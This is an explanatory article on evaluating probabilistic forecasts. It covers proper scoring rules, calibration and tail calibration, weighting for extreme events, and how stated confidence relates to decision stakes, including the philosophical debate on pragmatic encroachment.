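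The log score depends only on the density at the outcome. If the outcome is 130 days, two forecasts with the same density there get the same score, even if one puts the rest of its probability between 120 and 140 days and the other puts it above 300. The CRPS would score the first forecast better because more of its probability is near the outcome. Forecasters can also exploit the log score when a supposedly continuous quantity takes only certain values, such as whole numbers, by placing tall, thin spikes of density on those values. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in a forecasting competition in 2005.

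The table compares the four scores. To make them comparable, the last column is calculated as if every project took either 100 or 130 days. It gives the share of 130-day projects above which the wide forecast has the better average score.

| Score (lower is better) | Narrow, 100 days | Wide, 100 days | Narrow, 130 days | Wide, 130 days | Wide forecast wins above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 2.3 | 7.0 | 24.4 | 18.1 | 43% |
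| Log score | 3.22 | 4.32 | 7.72 | 4.82 | 27% |
| 90% interval score | 32.9 | 98.7 | 303.9 | 98.7 | 24% |
| Pinball loss at 95% | 0.8 | 2.5 | 12.9 | 1.0 | 12% |

The narrow forecast does better on all four scores when a project takes 100 days, and the wide one does better when it takes 130. But the scores differ greatly in how often projects must run long before the narrow forecast does worse on average. If 35% of projects take 130 days, the narrow forecast still does better on CRPS but worse on the other three.

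### Why honest scores disagree

Proper scores agree that the true distribution is best. They can rank wrong forecasts differently, and in practice nearly every forecast is somewhat wrong.

Gneiting and Raftery tested this on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each based on five runs of a weather model. The spread of the runs was too small, with typical errors 1.55 times the spread. They used a normal distribution centred on the average of the runs, multiplied the runs' standard deviation by a factor r, and looked for the r that gave the best average score. The best r was 1.62 under the CRPS, 1.72 under the 90% interval score and 2.41 under the log score. The log score favoured wider forecasts because the five runs sometimes agreed almost exactly, and a miss in such a case was penalised very heavily unless r was large. Two scores that look reasonable but are improper,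 the density at the outcome (without the logarithm) and the probability of landing within one millibar of it, were best at 0.05 and 0.02, which amounts to claiming near certainty.

The CRPS and the log score also rank errors in the stated spread differently. Suppose the length of a project has a standard deviation of 20 days. A forecaster who states 10 days will score 0.9 days worse than the best possible CRPS on average, and one who states 40 will score 1.8 days worse. The log score reverses the order, with an average penalty of 0.81 for stating 10 and 0.32 for stating 40. An evaluator who worries mainly about overconfidence in the size of outcomes therefore has a reason to report the log score alongside the CRPS.

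The disagreement also affects training. In experiments reported in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, researchers fine-tuned two models that predict values in data tables, using different proper scores as the training objective. The choice of objective changed how well the models did on the various scores, and training on a score did not always produce the best result on that score.

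### Coverage, the probability integral transform and sharpness

A score gives a ranking but doesn't explain what went wrong. For that, evaluators use separate checks.

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. If project lengths have a standard deviation of 20 days and the forecaster says 10, the 90% intervals will contain only 59% of outcomes. If the forecaster says 30, they will contain almost 99%.

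A fuller check is the earlier test of whether the values F(Y) spread evenly between 0 and 1. Statisticians call F(Y) the probability integral transform, or PIT. A project that takes 130 days has a PIT value of 0.999 under the narrow forecast and 0.84 under the wide one. Evaluators plot the PIT values from many forecasts as a histogram. A flat histogram is consistent with calibration, a U shape indicates that the distributions are too narrow, and a hump in the middle indicates that they are too wide. If the forecasts are consistently too low, the bars rise to the right. With 20 bars, each should hold 5% of outcomes. The forecaster who gives a standard deviation of 10 when the true one is 20 would have 41% of outcomes in the two end bars instead of 10%.

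*Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (Marx and Kuleshov, 2024) describes a way to reduce this to one number, the quantile calibration error. For each level q, the evaluator finds the share of outcomes that fell below the forecast's q-quantile, subtracts q, and squares the difference. The error is the sum of these squares. Its role for quantities is similar to that of expected calibration error for yes/no statements.

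People who keep track of their own forecasts can use a simpler test. The forum post *Use Normal Predictions* suggests forecasting with normal distributions, dividing each miss by the stated standard deviation, and taking the root mean square of the results, which should be about 1. The author had predicted 54% of the vote for Joe Biden in 2020, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and 15,000 Danish COVID deaths by 2022, with a standard deviation of 5,000. The actual figures were 52% and 3,200, so the misses were 0.67 and 2.36 standard deviations. Their root mean square is 1.73, so the author concludes that future intervals should be 73% wider. The size of a miss carries more information than whether the outcome fell inside an interval, but two forecasts are very few. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would score at least this badly about one time in 20, and the COVID forecast accounts for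 93% of the sum of the squared misses. Commenters also objected that many quantities have fatter tails than a normal distribution. One noted that the forecasting site Metaculus defaults to a logistic distribution because its tails are slightly heavier.

A forecaster can pass these checks without giving good forecasts, as the one who gave every house the nationwide distribution of flood damage did. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) simulated 10,000 outcomes, each drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that changed every time. One forecaster knew the current mean and gave the true distribution. Another ignored it and always gave the long-run distribution. Two more knew the mean but distorted their forecasts in ways that roughly cancelled out. All four had nearly flat PIT histograms.

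The CRPS does distinguish the first two, because it rewards sharpness as well as calibration. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, its expected value is 0.56 for the true distribution and 0.80 for the long-run one.

Comparing coverage and average width separately can still mislead. Gneiting and Raftery compared three ways of making 95% intervals for a simulated series whose uncertainty changed over time. All three covered 95% of outcomes. The intervals based on the true distribution had an average width of 4.00, while another method's averaged 3.79. That method made its intervals narrower when uncertainty was large, shrinking them to a single point in the most uncertain cases. Its misses there drew large penalties, so its interval score was worse, at 10.64 against 9.55 for the intervals based on the true distribution.

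### The problem of units

The CRPS is in the same units as the quantity, so a single score is easy to interpret, but this also makes an average over many questions hard to trust. Suppose the true standard deviation is 10 on one question and 10,000 on another. Doubling the stated standard deviation on the first raises the expected CRPS by as much as misstating it by 2.5% on the second. With a few hundred questions of mixed size, the average CRPS may depend almost entirely on the largest.

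Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, show that absolute and squared error share this problem and that the log score does not. Measuring a length in millimetres instead of metres adds the same constant to every forecaster's log score, so the differences stay the same. They also propose a scaled CRPS, which is proper and can be computed from samples. With the sign chosen so that lower is better, it is

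E|X − Y| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|.

Dividing by the forecast's spread makes the error relative, and the logarithm stops forecasters from inflating the spread to shrink the first term. In the building example, the wide forecast scores better if more than 34% of projects take 130 days, a threshold between those for the CRPS and the log score.

Another remedy is to take logarithms of the forecast and the outcome before computing the CRPS. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, applied this to seven models in the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub. On the original scale, the scores for two-week forecasts of cases grew roughly as the 0.88 power of the predicted number, so a forecast of 100,000 cases would have a typical score about 3,000 times that of a forecast of 10. On the log scale, the typical scores differed by a factor of only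 about two.

Taking logarithms also changes how much each error counts. A forecast of 100 is off by 30 whether the outcome is 130 or 70, but on the log scale the first error is 0.26 and the second is 0.36. In the COVID data, failing to predict the start of a wave mattered more on the log scale, and overshooting after a peak mattered less. The models' average rankings shifted, although the Hub's combined forecast still ranked first. Zero has no logarithm, so Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every count. When they tried adding 0.001 instead, the smallest countries had the most influence on the average.

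Taking the logarithm of the CRPS itself makes the score improper, and in a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, overconfident models then scored best. Dividing the forecast and the outcome by something known in advance, such as a country's population, keeps the score proper, but dividing by the eventual outcome can make it improper.

Many evaluators instead divide a forecaster's score by that of a baseline, such as a forecast based on historical averages. If they divide the forecaster's average score by the baseline's, the largest questions still dominate both averages. Dividing question by question weights the questions more evenly, but it gives forecasters an incentive to move their answers towards the baseline. The baseline scores well when the outcome lands near its centre, so dividing by its score magnifies everyone else's errors then. Gneiting and Raftery warn that even ratios of averages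 are generally improper, although for the Brier score the benefit of gaming them fades as the number of forecasts grows. Bosse and colleagues consider the practice largely unproblematic.

Whether to remove the effect of size depends on what the forecasts are for. Bolin and Wallin give the example of disease counts in counties of different sizes, where weighting every county equally would give each person in a small county more weight than each person in a large one. Someone who pays for errors in dollars also has reason to keep the original units, since a tenfold error on a $10 million bill matters more than one on a $10 bill. Using logarithms can also distort a forecast of expected loss, because a forecaster scored by squared error on the log scale does best by reporting the geometric mean. For a lognormal variable with an average of 100 and a spread parameter of 2, that is 13.5. Relative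 scores are better suited to comparing skill across unrelated questions, where the units depend on how each question happens to be worded.

### Scores for training people

Proper scores can be confusing to learn from. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, designed scores for Calibrate Your Judgment, an app in which people practise on thousands of questions and see their points after each one. The standard interval score had several drawbacks in user tests. People could lose points even when the correct answer was inside their interval, and they earned the same score whether it was at the edge or in the middle. People who gave a huge interval because they didn't know the answer received a huge penalty, and one terrible guess could cancel the points from many good ones.

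Greenberg shows that the known family of proper interval scores cannot fix all these problems, because the penalties for widening an interval and for missing it must follow the same function, so changing one changes the other. The app therefore uses two improper rules. The "Distance" rule is for questions where the rough size is obvious, such as historical dates. The "Order of magnitude" rule uses ratios instead of distances, for questions such as the number of trees in the United States. Both rules give up to 10 points, and give more for narrow intervals and for answers near the middle. An answer outside the interval loses points unless it is just beyond the edge, and the loss is capped at about 57 points. Under the Distance rule, the narrow forecast of the building project earns 7.5 points if the answer is 100 days and loses 2.7 if it is 130, while the wide forecast earns 5.0 and 3.2 points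 for the same answers.

The Distance rule gives people an incentive to misreport. Someone who believes the project will last 100 days, with a standard deviation of 20, would earn about 4.0 points on average by giving their honest 90% interval, from 67 to 133 days. They would earn about 4.2 by giving an interval from 56 to 144 days, even though it has a 97% chance of containing the answer. A user who learned to maximise points on such questions would therefore give intervals that are too wide. Greenberg accepts the loss of properness in exchange for feedback that people can understand within seconds, on the theory that this speeds up learning. Greenberg supports this choice with user testing of how the scores feel, but doesn't compare how well calibrated people become under proper and improper rules.

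## Can a score show whether extreme outcomes are forecast well?

Ordinary outcomes are far more common than extreme ones, so they largely determine a forecaster's average score. Someone who cares about disasters may therefore want to judge forecasters only on the forecasts they made before a disaster. The public often does this. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

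Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that if forecasts are scored only on the occasions when disaster struck, the best strategy is to predict disaster every time. Forecasters then have to choose between forecasting honestly and looking good after a catastrophe.

Suppose one building project in ten takes 130 days, the rest take 100, and no one can tell in advance which will be late. An honest forecaster gives each project a 10% chance of taking 130 days. An alarmist is certain every project will take 130 days. On the late projects alone, the alarmist has a perfect CRPS of 0 and the honest forecaster scores 24.3. Over all projects, the alarmist averages 27 and the honest forecaster 2.7.

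### Weighting by the outcome

A milder approach keeps every forecast but gives more weight to those that preceded a disaster. This also makes the score improper. Take a forecaster who believes that a flood has a 10% chance, and an evaluator who multiplies the Brier score by 10 whenever a flood occurs. If the forecaster announces p, the expected penalty is

0.1 × 10 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × p² = (1 − p)² + 0.9p².

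A forecaster who honestly announces 10% has an expected score of 0.82. The minimum is 0.47, at p = 1/1.9, or about 53%, so the forecaster does best by exaggerating the risk more than fivefold.

The same happens with full distributions. If the forecaster believes in a density g(y) and the evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome, the forecast with the best expected score has a density proportional to w(y)·g(y). Discarding all outcomes below a threshold gives them a weight of zero, so the forecast with the best expected score puts no probability below the threshold, however rarely outcomes exceed it.

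### Weighting by the threshold

The remedy is to attach the weights to the thresholds at which the evaluator checks the forecast. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

twCRPS = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{Y ≤ z})² dz,

where F is the forecast, Y the outcome, and w(z) a weight that the evaluator fixes in advance. The usual choice is a weight of 1 above some high threshold t and 0 below it. As in the ordinary CRPS, the squared term is the Brier score at one threshold, where honesty gives the best expected score. Because the weights do not depend on what happens, it also gives the best expected total.

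This score penalises false alarms. When the outcome falls below t, the indicator 1{Y ≤ z} equals 1 at every threshold that counts, and the score becomes

∫ (1 − F(z))² dz, over all z above t.

When the outcome is not above t, the score is zero only for a forecaster who gave no probability to values above t. With t = 120 days in the building example, the alarmist scores 0 on each late project and 10 on each of the others, for an average of 9. The honest forecaster averages 0.9, and someone who always says 100 days averages 1.0.

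*Huge Ensembles Part I* (Mahesh, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes a shortcut for forecasts that consist of samples. The evaluator raises every sample and outcome below t to exactly t, then computes the ordinary CRPS. If t is 120 days, a forecast of 90 days for a project that took 100 has no error, because both become 120. A forecast of 130 days for the same project still has an error of 10 days.

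Lerch and colleagues tested the remedy in a simulation with 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. The "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part and gave the true distribution. The "unconditional" forecaster always gave the long-run distribution. The "extremist" also knew the predictable part but added 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast.

| Forecaster (lower is better) | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, largest 5% of outcomes only | twCRPS above the same threshold, all outcomes |
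|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist scores best if only the largest outcomes count, but worst under the threshold-weighted score. However, the other two forecasters get almost the same threshold-weighted score, even though one knows much more than the other. The dilemma also depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When Lerch and colleagues made the predictable part large enough, the perfect forecaster scored best even on the extreme outcomes alone.

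### Forecasting record heat

The choice between these methods has affected a dispute about weather forecasting. Several studies had found that AI models, which learn from past weather, predict extremes less well than models that simulate atmospheric physics. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with the leading European physics model on record heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics model tended to do best when only records that actually occurred were scored, but the AI models generally did better on weighted scores that included all cases. The AI models missed more records, while the physics model raised more false alarms.

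These models are harder to compare because each gave a single number. Developers train such AI models to minimise squared or absolute error, which pushes forecasts towards the mean or median of the possible outcomes and away from the extremes. The physics model simulates one possible course of the weather. Even a weighted score does not treat the two kinds of model equally. Biegert and colleagues note that a weighted version of squared error penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size.

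Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* by comparing ensembles, sets of alternative forecasts that together represent a distribution. They tested two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against the European physics ensemble on land temperatures throughout 2022. They set the thresholds in advance from 1979–2017 weather, separately for each place, month and time of day. A record was any temperature above the highest value in that period.

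For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's threshold-weighted CRPS was 22% to 24% better than the physics ensemble's at every threshold from the 90th percentile up to records. WeatherGen's advantage rose from 16% to 20%. Statistically correcting the physics ensemble for its usual errors improved its score by only 11% to 12%.

The corrected ensemble also shows why judging forecasts only on the records that occurred can mislead. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39% to 45% of records were hotter than every member of the original physics ensemble. The correction reduced this to 9% to 16%, about the same as for WeatherNext 2, but partly by predicting too many records. Three days ahead, records occurred only 72% as often as the corrected ensemble's probabilities implied, compared with 97% for WeatherNext 2.

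### Nearly equal scores, different tails

Threshold weighting can compare forecasts at levels that outcomes sometimes exceed, but forecasts are harder to score far beyond those levels. In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove that no proper score can reliably distinguish the true distribution from forecasts with a heavier tail. For any proper score, a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible.

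The proof mixes a small share λ of a heavier-tailed distribution H into the true distribution G to make the forecast M = (1 − λ)G + λH. However small λ is, nearly all of M's probability far enough out comes from H, so M has the tail of H.

For example, suppose the true distribution, G, is exponential with a mean of 100, so the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x/100). A second distribution, H, has the same mean but a fat tail with an index of 1.5, so the chance is (1 + x/50)^(−1.5). The expected CRPS is 50 for a forecast of G and 50.0006 for a forecast that mixes 99% G with 1% H. But the mixture puts the chance of an outcome above 2,000 at one in 26,000, when the true chance is about one in 485 million.

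To see why this works for every proper score, write S(A, B) for the expected score of forecast A when outcomes follow B, with lower scores better. Imagine for a moment that outcomes follow M. Then M is the honest forecast and cannot do worse than G. Since a share 1 − λ of these outcomes comes from G and a share λ from H, anything M loses to G on the outcomes from G must be made up on those from H:

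(1 − λ)[S(M, G) − S(G, G)] ≤ λ[S(G, H) − S(M, H)] ≤ λ[S(G, H) − S(H, H)].

The last step holds because no forecast has a better expected score than H when outcomes follow H. The final bracket does not depend on λ, so M's disadvantage shrinks to zero as λ does. The argument relies only on properness and finite expected scores, so it also applies to the threshold-weighted CRPS.

Brehmer and Strokorb show that no score makes an honest report of the tail index the unique best answer, so asking for it directly doesn't help. Evaluators can score forecasts of the average loss in the worst 1% of cases if forecasters also report the level at which the worst 1% begins. Using many scores at once doesn't help either, according to *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*. A set of scores that always scored heavier-tailed forecasts worse than the truth by a fixed margin would have no upper limit on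 its penalties for tails that are too light, making it useless for ranking imperfect forecasts.

Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023) reply in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* that the same argument would rule out scoring much more ordinary properties, such as the variance. If a quantity has a standard deviation of 20 and one millionth of its probability is moved to a value a million units away, the standard deviation rises to about 1,000, but the expected CRPS gets worse by only about a millionth of a unit. Few people would conclude from this that scores are useless for forecasts with a normal distribution.

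More broadly, they argue that a score can assess only the range of values that the data reach. If the mixture were true, about nλ of n observations would come from the added distribution. With λ = 0.0001 and 1,000 observations, there is a 90% chance that none would, and then no statistical method could separate the two forecasts. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues add that people who study extremes often want to predict something they have data on, such as the heaviest rainfall of the year or the amount by which a river exceeds a high level.

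Brehmer and Strokorb partly agree, since they describe the tail index as mainly a tool for estimating quantities such as high quantiles. The reply is convincing for those quantities when the data extend that far, but less reassuring when the tail is very fat, because outcomes too rare to appear in the data can then account for most of the expected loss. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues accept that forecasts of such outcomes depend on a mathematical assumption about how the tail continues.

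### Tail calibration

Evaluators can also check directly whether a forecaster's probabilities of extreme outcomes can be trusted. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* proposes two checks, one for how often outcomes exceed a high threshold t and one for how far they exceed it. The check on frequency is the occurrence ratio:

share of outcomes above t / average forecast probability of exceeding t.

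A ratio above 1 means that the forecaster underestimates how often extremes occur. The check on severity uses the excess distribution,

F_t(x) = (F(t + x) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)),

which is the forecast probability that an outcome exceeds t by at most x, given that it exceeds t at all. For each outcome above t, the evaluator looks up the actual excess in this distribution. The resulting values, F_t(Y − t), should spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the ordinary test of calibration. A forecaster is tail calibrated if the occurrence ratio approaches 1 and the values approach an even spread as t rises towards the largest possible outcome.

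Both checks are necessary. A forecaster who doubles the probability of every outcome above t gets the severity right but has an occurrence ratio of 0.5. Another may predict the right number of extremes but expect them in the wrong cases. The occurrence ratio is then 1, but the outcomes that exceed t tend to exceed it by far more than forecast.

Ordinary calibration does not guarantee tail calibration. In an example adapted from the paper, a train is always between 0 and 10 minutes late, with every delay equally likely. Each day the forecaster tosses a coin. On heads, the forecast spreads probability evenly from 10 minutes early to 10 minutes late, and on tails, from 0 to 20 minutes late. The outcomes always fall in the upper half of the heads forecast and the lower half of the tails forecast. Over many days, their positions within the forecast ranges are evenly spread, so the forecaster passes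 the ordinary calibration test.

The forecaster predicts long delays badly. One train in ten is more than 9 minutes late, but the forecaster gives this a 5% chance on heads and a 55% chance on tails, or 30% on average. The occurrence ratio is therefore 0.33, and it falls to 0.04 for delays above 9.9 minutes. The forecast severity is also wrong, because the tails forecast allows for delays of up to 20 minutes and the train is never more than 10 minutes late.

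To show both checks in one plot, the evaluator computes

R_t(u) = (number of outcomes above t with F_t(Y − t) ≤ u) / (sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t)

and draws it as a curve for u between 0 and 1, with a separate curve for each threshold. A tail-calibrated forecaster's curves lie close to the diagonal at high thresholds. The height of a curve at u = 1 is the occurrence ratio, and its shape reflects the severity. For trains more than 9 minutes late, the curve climbs steeply to 0.18 at u = 0.09 and then slowly to 0.33.

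The paper uses these plots to compare two statistical corrections of the same 81,548 one-day forecasts of rain at 112 European weather stations. One correction is based on a logistic distribution and the other on a distribution from extreme value theory. The logistic version's CRPS was about 1% better, but its tail was much too light, while the extreme-value version's curves stayed close to the diagonal. Choosing between them by CRPS alone would have meant picking the worse one for warnings of heavy rain.

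Like ordinary calibration, tail calibration does not guarantee that a forecast is informative. Someone who gives the same long-run distribution every day can pass the checks, but evaluators can detect this by repeating the checks within groups of cases, such as days with similar weather.

### How many extremes are enough?

In practice, evaluators can test forecasts only up to a threshold that enough outcomes exceed. If a forecaster's probabilities imply k independent exceedances, chance alone typically moves the count by about √k. If the forecaster expects 5 exceedances and the true rate is twice as high, a standard test at the 5% level will detect the error only about 42% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time requires about 12 expected exceedances, or about 800 if the true rate is only 10% higher than forecast.

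Extremes are often not independent, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of extremes recorded. One heatwave can break records at thousands of neighbouring points on a map. Wessel and colleagues, who had only one year of data, warn that individual events strongly affected their results at particular locations.

The European rain study had roughly 400 outcomes above its highest threshold, 15 mm. For the forecasts based on extreme value theory, the test of severity gave a p-value of 0.01 at 10 mm and 0.83 at 15 mm. A low p-value is evidence of miscalibration. The higher p-value at 15 mm could mean that the forecasts are better calibrated there, or that the smaller sample made errors harder to detect. The p-value for the test of frequency fell from 0.13 at 10 mm to 0.04 at 15 mm.

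A shortage of data limits weighted scores too. In *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts*, Loveday and Hertneky (2025) compared an AI model with a detailed physics model on 32 months of US rainfall. When they compared forecasts over areas of similar size, the physics model had the better CRPS at every lead time up to 48 hours. Above the 99th percentile of rainfall, it was better only at short lead times. Above the 99.9th, its advantage was statistically significant in just one comparison, at six hours ahead. At each station, only about four six-hour periods in 32 months would normally exceed that level.

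Lerch and colleagues found that scores weighted toward the tail can make it harder to identify the better forecaster. They compared a true normal distribution with a fatter-tailed alternative, using samples in which they expected five outcomes to fall in the tail. When the tail threshold was extreme, tests based on the ordinary log score detected the wrong forecast far more often than tests based on weighted scores. This was because the two distributions also differed in the middle, and the weighted scores did not count that difference. The ordinary score loses this advantage if forecasters agree about ordinary outcomes and differ only about extremes.

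If no outcome has exceeded a threshold, the data provide only an upper limit on the probability of exceeding it. After n independent cases without an exceedance, the limit at 95% confidence is about 3/n. A thousand such cases are compatible with any probability up to 0.3%, so they can't distinguish a forecaster who says 0.1% from one who says 0.001%. In the earlier mixture example, it would take about 78,000 observations without an exceedance to rule out the false one-in-26,000 chance of an outcome above 2,000.

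## Should stated confidence change when more is at stake?

Under decision theory, a forecaster who is 90% confident should say 90% even when an error would be very harmful. A careful forecaster may be inclined to say 70% instead, but the harm an error would cause is not evidence about whether the statement is true. That harm should instead affect the decision threshold, which is the lowest probability of being right at which acting is better than holding back.

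### Deriving the threshold

Suppose someone gains 1 by acting on a statement that turns out true, loses λ by acting on one that turns out false, and gets nothing for holding back. If the statement has probability p, acting is worth on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × λ.

This is positive when

p > λ / (1 + λ).

| Loss if wrong (λ) | Decision threshold | Average result of acting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.8 |
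| 10 | 90.9% | −0.1 |
| 100 | 99.0% | −9.1 |

At 90% confidence, acting makes sense in the first case but not in the other two. The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain, so someone who could gain $10 or lose $100 also has a threshold of 90.9%.

Higher stakes can also lower the threshold for acting, because failing to act may be the worse mistake. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the example of someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by getting caught in the rain without one. The threshold is the loss from wrongly acting divided by the sum of the two losses, or 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9), so this person should carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 10%.

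Checking the answer is often a third option. Suppose the lawyer from the first example can settle either question with $10 worth of work. At 90% confidence, relying on an unchecked answer costs $2 on average for the month of the decision and $5,000 for the ruling, so only the ruling is worth checking. The lawyer should skip the check only above 50% confidence for the month and 99.98% for the ruling.

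Lowering the stated probability as a precaution can do harm. A user with λ = 4 has a threshold of 80% and gains 0.5 on average by acting on a statement that is 90% likely. If the forecaster says 70% to be safe, the user doesn't act and misses that gain, because the forecaster has adjusted for a risk that the user's threshold already accounts for. A forecaster with several users can't fix this with a better adjustment, since each user has a different threshold. The adjusted forecasts would also be miscalibrated, because 90% of the statements given 70% would turn out true. To guard against an error in the lawyer's brief, a language model can instead keep its 90% and recommend a check, although whether models do this is an empirical question.

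### Does knowledge depend on the stakes?

Some philosophers think stakes can affect whether a person knows something, as well as what they should do. In *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification*, Fantl and McGrath (2002) imagine a traveller in Boston who asks a stranger whether a train makes all the little stops, such as Foxboro. The stranger says yes, because the ticket office said so. The traveller is going elsewhere and hardly cares, and it seems natural to say they know the train stops in Foxboro. A second traveller, whose career depends on reaching Foxboro soon, overhears the same conversation. This traveller ought to check, and doesn't seem to know that the train stops there, despite having the same evidence.

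Jason Stanley made a similar case in 2005 with an example that Gao describes in *Varieties of Pragmatic Encroachment*. Hannah remembers that her bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago, and has to decide whether to queue on Friday or come back the next day. She seems to know that the bank will be open on Saturday if little depends on the cheque she is carrying, but not if a great deal depends on it.

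Pragmatic encroachment is the view that practical matters, such as how bad an error would be, help determine what people know or what they may justifiably believe outright. Its opponents, called purists, hold that only matters related to truth, such as the quality of the evidence, help determine this.

Fantl and McGrath admit that intuitions about the trains cannot settle the question, so they offer an argument. If you know that the train stops in Foxboro, you can act as if it does. But most of what people know has some small chance of being false. Someone who is 95% sure can reasonably act when λ is 1, where the threshold is 50%, but not when λ is 100, where it is 99%. If knowing something entitles a person to act on it, then someone facing the higher stakes does not know it. We could avoid this conclusion by saying that knowledge requires certainty, but then people know very little. Fantl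 and McGrath say in *Clarifying Pragmatic Encroachment* (2019) that they accept the role of stakes reluctantly, because they know of no adequate defence of that alternative.

The main objection to making knowledge depend on the stakes is that people would gain and lose it too easily. If the employer cancelled the interview in Foxboro, the worried traveller would then know where the train stops, without having learned anything about trains. Charity Anderson and John Hawthorne add a stranger case, in which a station attendant announces a $500 charge for answering questions. Checking is no longer worth the price, so the traveller should board, and appears to have gained knowledge because of the charge.

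Fantl and McGrath reply that the charge only makes boarding the best gamble. The traveller still can't take it for granted that the train goes to Foxboro, so they don't know it. Fantl and McGrath accept the odd result for the cancelled interview, but argue that purists have to accept similar ones. For example, a voter who knows that a politician is honest could lose that knowledge when incriminating emails appear, then regain it on learning that they were forged. This also feels too quick. But the comparison is limited, because the forgery is relevant to whether the politician is honest, while the interview has nothing to do with where the train stops.

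Purists can explain the examples in other ways. Keith Lehrer, whom Fantl and McGrath quote, thinks the worried traveller may know where the train stops but should be cautious about saying so, because saying "I know" means giving one's word. On this view, the stakes affect what people should assert but not what they know.

The dispute is mostly not about numerical probabilities. Fantl and McGrath themselves write that having a lot at stake in a proposition does not affect its probability, except in rare cases involving special background information. In *Can We Do Without Pragmatic Encroachment?*, Weatherson (2005) explains how belief can depend on stakes when probability doesn't. Roughly, people believe something outright if treating it as certain would not change their preferences among the options they are seriously considering. Suppose both travellers are 95% sure about Foxboro. Becoming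 certain would not change the first traveller's preferences, so the first believes it outright. The second thinks checking is worthwhile at 95% but would think it pointless if certain, and so does not fully believe it. Both are justified in being 95% sure, and that justification depends only on the evidence.

A few philosophers let practical matters affect probabilities. Gao cites Zoë Johnson King and Boris Babic, who argue that practical matters can help determine the probabilities a person starts with before receiving any specific information. The usual objection to changing probabilities later, without new evidence, is that it exposes people to a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose Hannah is 90% sure that the bank will be open when little is at stake, and 70% sure when a lot is. While the stakes are low, she is willing to pay $90 for a ticket that pays $100 if the bank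 is open. Once the stakes rise, she is willing to sell it for $70. If she makes both trades, she loses $20 whether or not the bank opens. Gao thinks such shifts may still be reasonable for people with limited time and mental capacity. That defends the shifts as a useful shortcut, but it gives a forecaster no reason to report the shifted probability.

When a language model makes a claim without giving a probability, it has reason to require more confidence if more is at stake. For example, a lawyer may rely on the statement "This ruling supports your client," so the model has reason to be surer before saying it when the case depends on the ruling. A stated probability, such as "There is a 90% chance that this ruling exists," needs no such adjustment. Words such as "probably" are less clear, since the severity of an event can affect how people use them.

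### Which users does the Brier score represent?

Different users need different thresholds, so an evaluator can't judge a general-purpose forecaster by a single decision. The Brier score avoids this problem by averaging over users.

Suppose each user has a threshold t between 0 and 1. The user loses t by acting on a false statement and 1 − t by not acting on a true one. Derr and colleagues call this a simple loss. The ratio of the two losses, t/(1 − t), is λ. A user who trusts the forecaster acts whenever the stated probability p is above t.

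If the statement is true, the users who lose are those who held back, with thresholds above p. Their losses add up to

∫ (1 − t) dt, for t from p to 1, which is (1 − p)²/2.

If it is false, the users who lose are those who acted, with thresholds below p. Their losses add up to

∫ t dt, for t from 0 to p, which is p²/2.

If users' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average loss is half the Brier penalty, which is (1 − p)² for a true statement and p² for a false one. For a false statement made at 90% confidence, the Brier penalty is 0.81 and the users' average loss is 0.405.

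Other proper scores correspond to other mixtures of users. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, note that all bounded proper scores for yes/no forecasts can be built from threshold decisions of this kind. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, similarly note that anyone who acts on a forecast with bounded payoffs is in effect scoring it with a proper score, and that every bounded proper score comes from some such decision.

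The Brier score averages over a mixture of users, few of whom would lose much more by acting on a false statement than they would gain by acting on a true one. The ratio of that loss to that gain, λ, is below 1 for half of the users, above 10 for about 9%, and above 100 for only 1%. Suppose a statement has a 99% chance of being true and the forecaster says 99.9%. This raises the expected Brier score by only 0.00008. But a user with λ = 500 should act only if the probability is above 99.8%, so the forecast leads them to act when they should hold back. They gain 1 if the statement is true and lose 500 if it is false, which is an average loss of about 4.

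The logarithmic score gives such users more weight. For a yes/no statement, it is −ln of the probability given to what happened, and the same integrals produce it when each threshold has weight 1/(t(1 − t)). In terms of λ, the range from 10 to 100 then has the same weight as the range from 1 to 10 or from 100 to 1,000. The forecaster who says 99.9% instead of 99% has an expected log score 0.014 worse.

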